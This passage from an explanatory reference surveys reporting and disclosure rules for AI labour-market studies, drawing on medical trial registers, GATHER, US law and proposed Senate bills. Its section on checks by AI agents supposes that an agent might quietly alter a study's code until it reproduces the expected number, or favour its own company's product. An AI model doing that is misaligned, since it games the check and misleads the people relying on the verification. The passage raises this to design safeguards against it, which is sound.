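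The wording of items matters too, because an editor can't enforce an item that two readers would judge differently. The ARRIVE assessors almost always agreed on whether a title named the species (kappa 0.90), but they agreed no more often than expected by chance on whether a paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test (kappa −0.03). Readers would probably agree on whether a study "gives the O\*NET version number", but not on whether it "describes AI capabilities adequately".

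### GATHER, a checklist for modeled numbers

AI exposure studies and projections calculate their results from many inputs instead of measuring outcomes as trials do. Their closest medical equivalent is the global health estimate. Stevens, Hogan and Boerma (2016), in *Improving reporting of health estimates*, explain that statisticians use models when a country has poor data or none. For a country without recent surveys, they might estimate child deaths from an old survey, national income and trends in neighboring countries. Researchers do something similar when they score Danish jobs for exposure using American task lists.

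In 2013, experts meeting at the World Health Organization agreed that the methods behind such figures were not transparent enough. A working group then wrote the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), published in 2016. They apply to studies that combine several data sources into estimates that vary by place or time. The 18 items translate easily:

| Items | What authors must report | In a study of AI and work |
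|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | What they estimated, for whom and when; funders | Employment of people aged 22–25, by month; free AI credits |
| 3–4 | How they found and obtained data; rules for leaving data out, and every one-off exclusion | Access to payroll records; dropped occupations |
| 5–6 | Each source's origin, population, collection method, years, age and sex range, measurement method and sample size; likely biases | Dates of the O\*NET ratings; who the AI company's users are |
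| 7–8 | Sources of any other inputs; all input data in a usable file, or a contact for data they can't share | Task scores as a spreadsheet; the payroll company's research office |
| 9–12 | An overview and every step, with formulas; how they chose the model; results of any tests of it | Weights, crosswalk and cut-offs; results with other exposure measures |
| 13, 16 | The size of the uncertainty, how they calculated it, and which sources of it they left out | Whether the interval reflects disagreement between raters |
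| 14–15 | How to get the code; results in a usable file | Repository address; one row per occupation |
| 17–18 | Comparison with other evidence; reasons for any change from earlier estimates; limitations | Why a productivity forecast fell from 1.8 points to about 1 |

Item 13 would add the most to current practice in studies of AI and work. Most papers print a confidence interval, but readers tend to assume that it covers every kind of error. For the invented study with three AI raters, whose combined employment effect was −1.1 points with a standard error of 0.5, the statement could be short:

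> Our 95% interval runs from −2.1 to −0.1 points. It reflects sampling error in the payroll records and disagreement among the three models that rated the tasks, but not errors that all three models share, errors in the crosswalk, or changes in AI since the ratings.

GATHER is weaker on sensitivity analysis. Item 12 requires authors to report the results of sensitivity analyses only if they ran them, so a team that ran none still complies. A version for studies of AI and work should make these analyses compulsory.

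The GATHER guidelines cover past and current health, not forecasts. The review *Ancillary health effects of climate mitigation scenarios as drivers of policy uptake* nevertheless applied them to studies that often project the health effects of climate policy, and found that most complied, although none mentioned GATHER. A checklist for economic projections would still need an extra item on assumptions about the future, such as how fast AI costs will fall.

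Cokljat, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting of health estimates prior to GATHER*, measured how well researchers reported these things beforehand. They scored 212 journal articles and United Nations reports from 2010 to 2015, and the average study covered 47% of the points that applied to it. The shares for individual points were very uneven:

| Point | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|
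| Discussion of results alongside existing evidence | 94% |
| Overview of the method | 93% |
| A measure of uncertainty | 73% |
| Every step of the analysis in detail | 38% |
| Which sources of uncertainty the measure covers | 19% |
| Input data in a usable file | 6% |
| How to get the code | 3% |

Nearly all authors outlined their method, but hardly any gave outsiders what they needed to repeat it. Cokljat and colleagues didn't score item 6, on biases in the input data, because they lacked the expertise to judge it across so many diseases. An editor checking a study of AI and work would have the same trouble judging whether a task list describes nursing well.

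These figures are a baseline and can't show whether GATHER improved anything. Researchers have since used the guidelines to grade published work, as in a 2024 review of 18 studies on rare diseases, *A systematic review of studies that estimated the burden of chronic non-communicable rare diseases*. Staff of the World Health Organization and UNICEF also used them to check their own vaccination estimates in *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage (WUENIC)*. They warn that compliance indicates only that users have the key information to judge an estimate, not that the estimate is good. To find out whether GATHER changed reporting, someone would have to score a sample of studies published since 2016 on the same points and compare them with similar studies that the guidelines don't cover, in case reporting was improving anyway.

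## Legal duties and funding conditions: trial registers and evidence used in policy

The COMPare team relied on the dated plans that researchers had posted on public registers. Medical editors made posting these plans standard practice by refusing to publish trials without one. US law later required researchers to post results as well. Economists, research funders and government agencies have since tried similar rules.

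### No registration, no publication

If a drug company runs five trials and publishes only the two that favor its product, doctors who read those papers won't know that the other three exist. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include The Lancet, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine, announced a rule to prevent this. Its journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient.

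The rule applied to trials that began recruiting on or after July 1, 2005. Trials already under way had until September 13 to register. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) listed 20 items that a registration must contain, including the funder, the target number of patients, the main outcome, and when researchers would measure that outcome. The editors would reject entries with blank or uninformative fields, such as the "investigational drug" that some companies had been entering instead of the drug's name.

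ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest register, held 13,153 trials before the rule and 22,714 a month after it took effect, according to the editors' review (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007, *Update on Trials Registration*). By April 2007 it held over 40,000. Some of the initial jump came from trials already under way that had to be registered by the September deadline. Japan's register had a similar peak that month, but monthly registrations then stayed below 40 for about two and a half years (*Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*).

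Laine and colleagues wrote that registration had gone from the exception to the rule. Registration before the first patient enrolls, which is the purpose of the policy, spread much more slowly. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which the share of trials registered in advance rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013. More recent studies found shares of 59% in rheumatology and 69% for Swiss trials.

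Trials published in journals that follow the editors' rule are more often registered in advance. Among COVID-19 trials, 69% of those in such journals were, compared with 26% in other journals, according to *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*. Better-run trials may go to those journals anyway, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

The BMJ study followed 176 trials, submitted between 2019 and 2021, that broke the rule on advance registration. Most were registered late, by a median of 193 days, and 23 were never registered. Other journals eventually published 155 of the 176 (88%), and 96 of those 155 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the same rule. Only about a sixth of the published papers disclosed the problem. Among the trials registered late, 72 authors answered The BMJ's question about registration, and 60 of them wrongly said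 that they had registered in advance.

A careful editor can therefore delay a paper by a few months, but can't prevent its publication if other editors don't check. Checking takes little work, since anyone can compare the registration date with the date the first patient enrolled. Blanco and colleagues took the enrollment date from the manuscript because some authors later change the start date on the register.

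### A legal duty to post results

Registering a trial makes its existence public, but not its results. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The sponsor is the organization or person who starts and controls the trial.

For a decade it was unclear exactly which trials the law covered. A 2012 study found that 22% of trials had reported results, and a 2015 study found that 13.4% had done so within a year, but both counted some exempt trials. The Final Rule, a detailed regulation that took effect in January 2017, settled most of the questions about coverage. It also confirmed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day. Most studies on the register still fall outside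 the law, including observational studies and early safety trials.

The first results required under the new regulation were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), downloaded the whole register repeatedly and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors reported 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% at any time. The on-time share stopped improving in July 2018. Companies reported on time more often than universities, and the US government did so least often, at 31.4%.

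The share with results has risen since. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025 a public tracker run by the same Oxford group counted results for 20,039 of 25,691 due trials, or 78%. The paper describes these results as posted within a year, but the figure probably includes late ones, because the remaining 22% is close to the share of due trials with no results at all. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) cites an independent tracker that puts that share at 21.5%.

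The rise from 64% to 78% doesn't show that sponsors have become more punctual, because the 2019 count came less than two years after the first deadline, and by 2025 many sponsors had had years to post late results. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that, for studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, the average time to posting still exceeded the one-year limit.

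The FDA's internal analysis found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law have no results on the register, a worse figure than the tracker's. The two figures differ because outsiders can't always tell which trials the law covers. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, says the FDA has to search each trial's files to be sure.

### Eight notices and no fines

The FDA begins enforcement with a warning letter called a pre-notice. If the sponsor doesn't respond adequately, the agency can issue a formal notice, and if the sponsor still does nothing within 30 days, the agency can impose a fine. By April 2026 it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of formal notices lists response letters in six of its eight cases and no fines.

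Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, more than the agency has sent in 13 years, and to fine sponsors who ignored them. In its reply, FDA (2024) agreed to make its pre-notices public. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, it declined to impose the fines, citing its discretion.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. TranspariMED had suggested this and expects it to bring in hundreds of missing results, because similar reminders have worked in Europe. Law professor Christopher Morten, who led the petition, worried that the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted fines. The FDA said automated email made the best use of limited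 resources.

In October the FDA also sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The letter to Duchesnay concerns a trial of a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnant adolescents, a group whose doctors have few other trials to consult.

### Refusing a paper and fining a sponsor

| | Medical journals' rule | US law |
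|---|---|---|
| What researchers must do | Register before the first patient enrolls | Post results within a year |
| Who has to act | An editor, who already has the paper | An FDA official, who has to open a case |
| Penalty | That journal won't publish the trial | Fines of more than $10,000 a day |
| Use of the penalty | The BMJ rejected many trials, and most appeared elsewhere | No fines |

The journals got quick results with a mild penalty because researchers wanted to publish in them. An editor can easily refuse a paper, while the FDA has to investigate before it can act. For the same reason, the American Economic Association's code check works better than a request after acceptance, because it comes while authors still need the journal's approval.

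However, journals cannot make a sponsor publish. The maker of a drug that failed in a trial may be happy to leave the result unpublished. University researchers also have little reason to spend months writing up a disappointing result, though TranspariMED thinks they deliberately conceal results less often. Only a legal duty or a funding condition can require sponsors and researchers to report these results.

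An unenforced law also seems to be better than none. Universities have lawyers and compliance staff who take a legal duty seriously even when a fine is unlikely. Malički and colleagues studied 1,091 trials linked to seven California universities, 92 of which were legally required to report results. Of those 92, only two were overdue trials that a California university was responsible for reporting. Of all 1,091 trials, 46% had results on the register. The legally covered trials may differ in other ways, such as having support from larger offices, but a similar contrast appears over time in neurology and psychiatry. *Design, reporting, and research focus of neurology and psychiatry drug trials (2020–2023)* finds that about 20% of completed trials posted results before 2007 and roughly 60% since.

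### Economists' plans

The American Economic Association opened a register for randomized trials in 2013, and since 2018 its journals have required researchers to register field experiments there. The rule is looser than the one for medical trials, because researchers may register after seeing the results, as long as they do so before submitting the paper.

Eliot Abrams, Jonathan Libgober and John List concluded in a 2020 working paper that over 90% of randomized trials in economics were not registered, and that only half of the registered trials had been registered before the intervention began. Most of these early registrations were too vague to restrict what the researchers could report. In their model of researchers' incentives, banning late registration could increase the number of registrations, because researchers could no longer wait to see whether registering was worth it.

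A detailed plan helps only if the paper follows it. George Ofosu and Daniel Posner (2021) read 195 plans from the association's register and a political science register, and compared 93 of them with the resulting papers. Some papers left out planned hypotheses, and others tested new ones without telling readers. COMPare had found the same in medicine. Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and two colleagues (2024) looked for statistical signs of selective reporting, such as too many results just past the threshold for significance. Registration alone made no clear difference, but papers with a full analysis plan had fewer of these signs.

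Most studies of AI and employment use existing records, so researchers may have seen the data before writing an analysis plan. They can still register a plan for future data. A team studying payroll records could publish its exposure measure, age band, starting month and controls now, then apply them unchanged to next year's records. Readers would then know that the team hadn't chosen those settings to suit the new results.

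### Conditions on research money

Funders can make data sharing a condition of the grant. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, has required a data-sharing plan from every applicant whose project will generate scientific data since January 25, 2023. Its 2003 policy covered only projects that asked for at least $500,000 in a year. Researchers should now share the data when they publish or when the grant ends, whichever comes first, and may limit access for legal, ethical or technical reasons. The approved plan becomes a term of the grant, and NIH can take a breach into account when the researcher next applies.

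Compliance can't be measured well yet, because a five-year grant awarded in 2023 runs until 2028. Evidence from a related NIH policy is discouraging. The policy, which took effect in January 2017, required researchers to post results for every trial NIH funds. In 2022 the inspector general of NIH's parent department checked 72 NIH-funded trials and found that about half had not reported results on time. NIH had kept funding researchers who broke the rule.

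Written offers to share data are also unreliable. Mirko Gabelica and two colleagues (2022) requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers that promised to share them on request. They received data for 122, or 6.8%. A funder that only collects data-sharing plans will probably learn little about whether researchers share their data. It would learn more by asking for a link to the deposited data before releasing the final payment, though the evidence for this comes from journals and nobody has tested it on NIH's policy.

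### The Information Quality Act

The US Information Quality Act, passed in December 2000 as a short provision in a spending bill, governs the quality of information that federal agencies publish. Guidelines issued in 2002 require agencies to let affected people request corrections. Under the same guidelines, information likely to influence important decisions must be transparent enough for qualified outsiders to reproduce it. If privacy or trade secrets prevent that, the agency must run especially rigorous robustness checks and report which ones it ran.

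Supporters say it is only fair that a company or town harmed by a government report can challenge its errors. Critics say well-funded industries use the procedure to overwhelm agencies with objections and delay regulation.

The act is hard to enforce in court. The Salt Institute, a trade group, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued under the act for unpublished data from a government-funded trial of salt and blood pressure. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected their case, ruling that the act gives nobody a legal right to the information or to its correctness. Agencies decide requests under the act themselves.

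The act leaves much to the judgment of the officials who apply it. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cited it when changing its web page on vaccines and autism to say that the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not evidence-based. Many large studies have found no link, and the act had not changed since they came out. Medical associations condemned the new wording.

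### The EPA rule and its annulment

On January 6, 2021, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a rule on the studies behind its major regulations. When assessing how much harm a given amount of a pollutant causes, the EPA would give greater weight to studies whose underlying data outsiders could use to check the results. The first draft, from 2018, would generally have excluded other studies.

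Andrew Wheeler, who then ran the agency, argued that Americans should be able to see the science behind rules they have to pay for. Supporters had long called undisclosed research "secret science". Opponents included the editors of leading scientific journals, who strongly favor open data but argued that an agency should use all the relevant evidence.

The EPA's rule favoring studies with open data lasted less than a month. A federal judge in Montana found that the agency had wrongly treated it as an internal procedure, which would have let it take effect at once. The new administration then asked the court to annul the rule, and the judge did so on February 1. He did not rule on whether favoring such studies is a good idea.

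### What happens to studies of confidential records

The dispute was largely about one study, published in 1993, for which Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in six US cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on the study when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and removing names would not have protected it, because a date of death and a small city can identify a person.

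Critics say open-data rules would discard some of the best evidence on human health, even when no one has found fault with it. Studies that follow people for decades and record medical details have the data that is hardest to make public. The rules therefore help anyone who wants weaker regulation, whatever the studies show.

Supporters reply that a confidential study can be wrong, that billions of dollars are at stake, and that opponents can't be expected to accept its findings on trust. They also point out that the final EPA rule accepted restricted access to sensitive data and let the head of the agency make exceptions. Critics saw the exceptions as part of the problem, because a political appointee would decide which confidential studies counted.

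The reply about trust is a good argument for checking a study's findings, but it doesn't show that the data must be public. Harvard gave its records to a team chosen by the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry fund jointly. The team reran the analysis, tried other methods and largely confirmed the findings in 2000. Industry had a say in who did the checking, and no participant's record was published.

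### "Gold standard science"

In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It defines such science by nine qualities, including being reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and free of conflicts of interest. Agencies must publish the data and models they hold that support influential findings, unless law, privacy or business confidentiality prevents it. Unlike the EPA's first draft, the order doesn't require agencies to ignore a study because its records aren't public.

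The White House presented the order as an answer to falling trust in science and to published findings that others couldn't reproduce. It cited guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic, which it said a teachers' union had influenced. Many scientists supported the nine qualities but opposed the way the order enforces them. Each agency must let a senior appointee handle alleged violations, and thousands of researchers signed an open letter warning that appointees could use this power to overrule or punish scientists whose findings they disliked.

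The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and NIH and other agencies published plans for carrying out the order that August. Also in August, a second order told agencies to favor research applicants who commit to gold standard science, which tied funding to that commitment. The agencies' plans mostly describe general principles and existing programs, so it is hard to tell from them how an agency would treat a particular study.

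The wording of an agency's evidence requirement can affect which studies of AI and jobs it favors. Apollo's wage paper uses public files, while the payroll study of young workers uses records that ADP won't release. An agency that required only downloadable data would prefer the Apollo paper, even though its authors posted no code and left unclear what their main figure measures. If the agency instead required an independent rerun of the analysis on the real records, neither paper would pass yet, but both research teams could do something about that.

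## Who could require these disclosures for studies of AI and work

An agency that wanted an independent rerun of a study of AI and jobs would usually have to arrange one itself, because most of these studies reach the public before any journal has checked them. *GPTs are GPTs* circulated as a preprint for about 15 months before Science published it. The payroll study of young workers has shaped the debate as a working paper since 2025, and the Apollo wage study is an investment firm's white paper. Banks publish forecasts too, and Chanoi (2026), in *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work*, cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs report that predicted 7% growth in GDP over ten years.

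### How the 2023 scores reached policy

Lund and colleagues point out that other authors who reused the 2023 exposure scores did not always mention the limitations that Eloundou and colleagues had stated. Newer methods that address those limitations have stayed mostly among researchers, while the papers that policymakers read still use the 2023 scores.

The link can be indirect. The chart by Lund and colleagues includes a 2026 paper on career paths by Justin Heck and colleagues, which relies on the scores only through two later studies. In July 2026 Heck, who works for the advocacy group Opportunity@Work, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could "hollow out" midlevel jobs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Anyone checking the research behind his paper would have to go back through both studies to find a rubric about the AI of 2023.

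A rule that applied only to journal articles would miss much of this chain. Researchers need to attach the information to a number when they first publish it, and anyone who reuses the number needs to copy the information too. One line would be enough, such as "2023 preprint scores, rated by GPT-4, half credit for added software."

### Journals, working papers and preprints

Journals have the most leverage because authors need their approval. A data editor could ask for the raw ratings, prompts and tool list as part of the usual replication package, but officials and reporters have often used the results by then.

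Working-paper series could require these disclosures before papers reach journals. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which runs the best-known series in US economics, issues more than 1,200 papers a year without peer review. It already requires authors to disclose relevant financial relationships, so it could also require a one-page sheet on the task list, the AI assumptions and access to the data. Economists value a place in the series, which gives the bureau some leverage, though authors can post the same paper on a personal website instead.

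Preprint servers have less leverage, since authors they turn away can use another free site, but they can still require disclosures. medRxiv, the main server for medical preprints, makes authors state their funding, competing interests and data availability, and confirm that they have followed any relevant reporting guidelines. It displays the answers with the paper. Its staff screen submissions but don't check each paper against a checklist, so this approach could have the same result as the PLOS ONE trial, where authors filled in a form but hardly changed their papers. Servers can also tighten their terms, as arXiv did in October 2025 when it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review.

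### Funders and the owners of the data

Funders can withhold the last payment until researchers deposit their files, though experience at the National Institutes of Health shows that a condition does little unless someone enforces it. Lee notes that grants for studying AI's effects on labor go largely to economists, so a few funders could set terms for much of the academic work. They could not set terms for banks and AI companies, which pay for their own studies.

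AI companies and payroll firms hold data that researchers need and can end access at any time. Lee thinks they are unlikely to disclose proprietary data voluntarily and calls for partnerships between government, business and universities. Anthropic chose to run its pilot with outside teams and could stop. Journals and agencies can press a company only by declining to use its figures until it describes how it produced them and lets someone else rerun the calculation.

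### The AI Workforce Research Hub

The US Department of Labor has the largest effort to collect company data for public use. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the department to work with the government's main statistical agencies to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. That fall, a group including Erik Brynjolfsson urged the department to make timely data on AI's labor market effects a top priority, according to HR Brew's *DOL to tap Big Tech and others for AI workplace data*.

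In April 2026 an official said the Labor Department's AI workforce hub would open in "the coming months" and could become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work" (FedScoop, *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*, 2026). In July the department's *AI Workforce Hub* page still described it in the future tense. In August the acting labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, said that "the government does not have the data" and that the department had signed memorandums with technology companies and would publish the findings. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the companies sharing data (Axios, *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026).

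The hub has 41 founding partners, among them Microsoft, LinkedIn, Walmart and the payroll software firms UKG and Workday. They do not include Anthropic or ADP, whose records underlie much of the evidence discussed so far. Many of the partners sell AI or hiring software, so they have an interest in what the hub finds. The hub's page says the partners have committed to share data, but it lists no rules for how they must describe that data.

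The hub could easily set such rules, because it will decide which company figures to publish. It could decline any that come without an explanation of who is counted, how the company classified their work and what it left out. The guidelines under the Information Quality Act are already a step in that direction. The research group GovAI has also made proposals for the hub. The group's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* suggests ways to collect and analyze data often enough for policymakers to respond.

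The department also has a political reason to let outsiders rerun its figures. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, accusing her without evidence of rigging jobs data, and Sonderling concedes that many people no longer trust the bureau. Readers who distrust the department would have less reason to doubt a figure that outsiders had recalculated.

### Bills on reporting AI's effects on jobs

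Members of Congress introduced six bills on AI's labor market effects between March 2025 and March 2026, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. Two of them would require employers to report AI's role in job losses. Of these two Senate bills, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) is broader for employers, and the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* does more about research methods.

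| | Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108) | PREPARE Act (S. 3339) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Josh Hawley (Republican), Mark Warner (Democrat) | Jim Banks (Republican), John Hickenlooper (Democrat) |
| Introduced | November 5, 2025 | December 3, 2025 |
| Who would report | Major companies and federal agencies | Employers that must give notice of a mass layoff |
| What they would report | Layoffs, unfilled jobs, hiring and retraining due to AI, every quarter | Whether AI was a substantial factor, what kind of AI, and the share of job losses due to it |

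Neither bill appears to have become law. In mid-June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills, showed only one enacted AI law, which concerned intimate images. At the Senate hearing on July 29, the PREPARE Act's sponsors were still asking colleagues for support.

GovAI questions whether employers can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Suppose a company cuts 100 jobs in a year when its sales fell and it also bought AI software. The PREPARE Act would accept a good-faith estimate of AI's share, so one company could report 10% and another in the same position 60%, and both would comply. New York State added a question about AI to its layoff notices in March 2025, and according to press reports that summer, no employer had answered yes. That could mean AI had caused no layoffs, or that employers preferred not to report them.

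The PREPARE Act's rules for the government's own forecasts are closer to a reporting standard. For at least 15 occupations, the Labor Department would normally forecast employment two, four and eight years ahead, giving a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile of what it expects. It would have to describe its data, assumptions and modeling steps in enough detail for others to evaluate the forecasts independently. After the official figures came out, it would score each forecast against a simple benchmark, such as a continued trend. With 15 occupations, about nine outcomes should fall inside the ranges if they were well judged, and if only three did, the forecasters were probably too confident.

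The bill would also set up a program through which AI companies could volunteer usage data. The data would stay confidential, but companies would have to include a description of the sources, the method and the known gaps. In total, the bill would authorize $53.5 million over five fiscal years, a third of it for the forecasts.

At the hearing, witness Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples." Another witness, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, proposed linking firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, which they can't do with ADP's anonymous records.

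### Officials and reporters

Opinion polls, which also reach the public without passing through a journal, offer a precedent. Members of the British Polling Council, a trade body, must publish their question wording and full tables within two working days of a poll's release. The council has no power over other firms, but a newspaper can decline to report polls published without tables.

A reporter covering an exposure figure could ask what the authors assumed AI could do and how the figure would change under another reasonable assumption. If the authors can't answer, the reporter can say so in the story. Officials sometimes face similar scrutiny. In 2017 the chair of the UK Statistics Authority wrote a public letter rebuking Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, for misusing a figure on payments to the European Union. Such a letter takes little effort, but it doesn't force anyone to stop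 using the number.

### Checks by staff and by AI agents

The association's laboratory already handles about 400 articles a year and could not also check every white paper and preprint on AI. AI agents could do some of this work. The AI-assisted workflow in *Scaling Reproducibility* succeeded with nearly all the political science studies that had an accessible replication package, but authors would still have to deposit their files.

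Older tests had worse results and show what agents are likely to miss. In 2025 Abel Brodeur and colleagues reported an experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and others let it lead the work with little guidance. The teams led by ChatGPT reproduced far fewer results than the others. The teams without AI also found more major errors than either group that used it. That same year Chuxuan Hu and colleagues published REPRO-Bench, a test in which agents judge how reproducible 112 social science papers are. The best existing agent matched the human assessment for 21.4% of the papers, and an agent the team built for the task matched it for 36.6%.

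AI models have improved a great deal since then, so these success rates are out of date. But an agent can still run a study's code without noticing that it is wrong. If an agent reran the invented study with the swapped occupation codes, it would get the published loss of 3 points and might pass the study. The instructions should therefore tell the agent to compare the code with the paper's description, step by step. The agent should also log every change it makes, because it might otherwise alter the code until it gets the expected number. Agents from at least two companies should check any study of an AI company's product, since one of the agents may come from the company with an interest in the result.

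A rough estimate shows what this might cost for 500 studies a year:

- **Students only.** At the association's rate of about $350 an article, which leaves out supervisors, the bill is $175,000.
- **Agents first.** Assume $50 in AI charges per study, the cap that the Center for AI Safety set for most agents on freelance projects, plus one staff hour at $40 to read the log. That comes to $45,000. If students then had to recheck a quarter of the studies, they would add about $44,000, for a total of $89,000.

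The AI charge, the staff hour and the quarter are guesses, and neither estimate includes the cost of secure access to private records. Even so, five years of student checks would cost less than 2% of what the PREPARE Act authorizes.

### Objections to a reporting rule

Companies can't publish payroll records or chatbot conversations, but a disclosure rule doesn't have to require that. A trusted outsider can instead rerun the analysis on the private records, as happened with the air pollution study of six cities. The PREPARE Act would also have the Bureau of Labor Statistics assess ways to give researchers secure remote access to individual records.

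Delay is a serious problem when AI changes every few months. Arthur Seibold's paper took 17 months from submission to acceptance, and an exposure study held up that long would describe AI systems that few people still used. But a disclosure sheet takes only hours to fill in, and the ARRIVE form added only about three days at PLOS ONE. Authors can publish at once with a note that nobody has rerun the analysis yet. Updates will also be faster if the code already works.

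Small teams would find it harder than a bank would to produce a full replication package, and a rule that only academics followed would burden the most open researchers. Whoever wants to rely on a number should therefore pay for the expensive checks. The American Economic Association already pays for its own checks, and an agency could pay to check a study it plans to use.

The trial at PLOS ONE supports the worry about box-ticking, and AI tools make it easier to fill in a form with plausible text. Verifiable items are harder to fake. An agent can confirm that the O\*NET version has the stated number of tasks or that the deposited ratings average to the published score, but it can do little to verify an item such as "limitations discussed."

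Disclosure rules, including requirements to share code, can't make an estimate valid, but they can help outsiders find out what went wrong when one fails. British pollsters published their tables before the 2015 general election, and most still failed to predict the Conservative lead. An inquiry then used the pollsters' raw data to show that unrepresentative samples were the main cause.

### A minimum for every number, and more for policy

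The following scheme is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. Every published number would come with a page of facts, but a full check would be required only when a government uses the number, for example in an official forecast, a regulation or a decision about who qualifies for retraining money.

| | Any published number | Numbers used in policy |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What it measures, for whom and when | The equation or calculation behind it |
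| Tasks and AI | Task list and version; what AI can do, with which tools, on what date | Weights, crosswalk and every rating, in usable files |
| Ratings and data | Who or what rated the tasks; where the data came from and how to apply for them | Code in a permanent repository; an independent rerun on the real records |
| Sensitivity | The result under the alternative that changes it most | Results with several raters and exposure measures, and other reasonable choices |
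| Interests | Who paid, and who could change the text | Confirmation from the data owner that it supplied the records |
| Updates | The version, and what changed since the last one | A registered plan for the next update; a later score for any forecast |

The sensitivity item is the most demanding part of the minimum because authors have to rerun their analysis and may not like the result. It belongs there because most readers will never see the files. Several exposure measures are worth requiring for policy because they capture different things. In a 2025 study described by Lund and colleagues, Morgan Frank and two colleagues combined five sets of scores, which together explained 18 percentage points more of the variation in occupations' unemployment risk than education, skills and region did alone.

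Working-paper series, preprint servers and newsrooms could ask for the minimum disclosures now, since this needs no new law. For policy uses, the agency that wants to use a study's estimate would arrange and pay for rerunning the study. If the rerun fails or isn't possible, the agency should label the study but not exclude it. The first draft of the Environmental Protection Agency's data rule would have excluded such studies.

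To meet the minimum, Apollo's wage paper would have to include what its exposure measure assumes about AI and print the 1.7% estimate beside the 6.7% one. The payroll study of young workers already discloses nearly everything in the first column. For policy use, someone outside the Stanford team would have to run the code on ADP's records. If ADP refused access, an agency could still cite the study, with a note that nobody independent had checked it.
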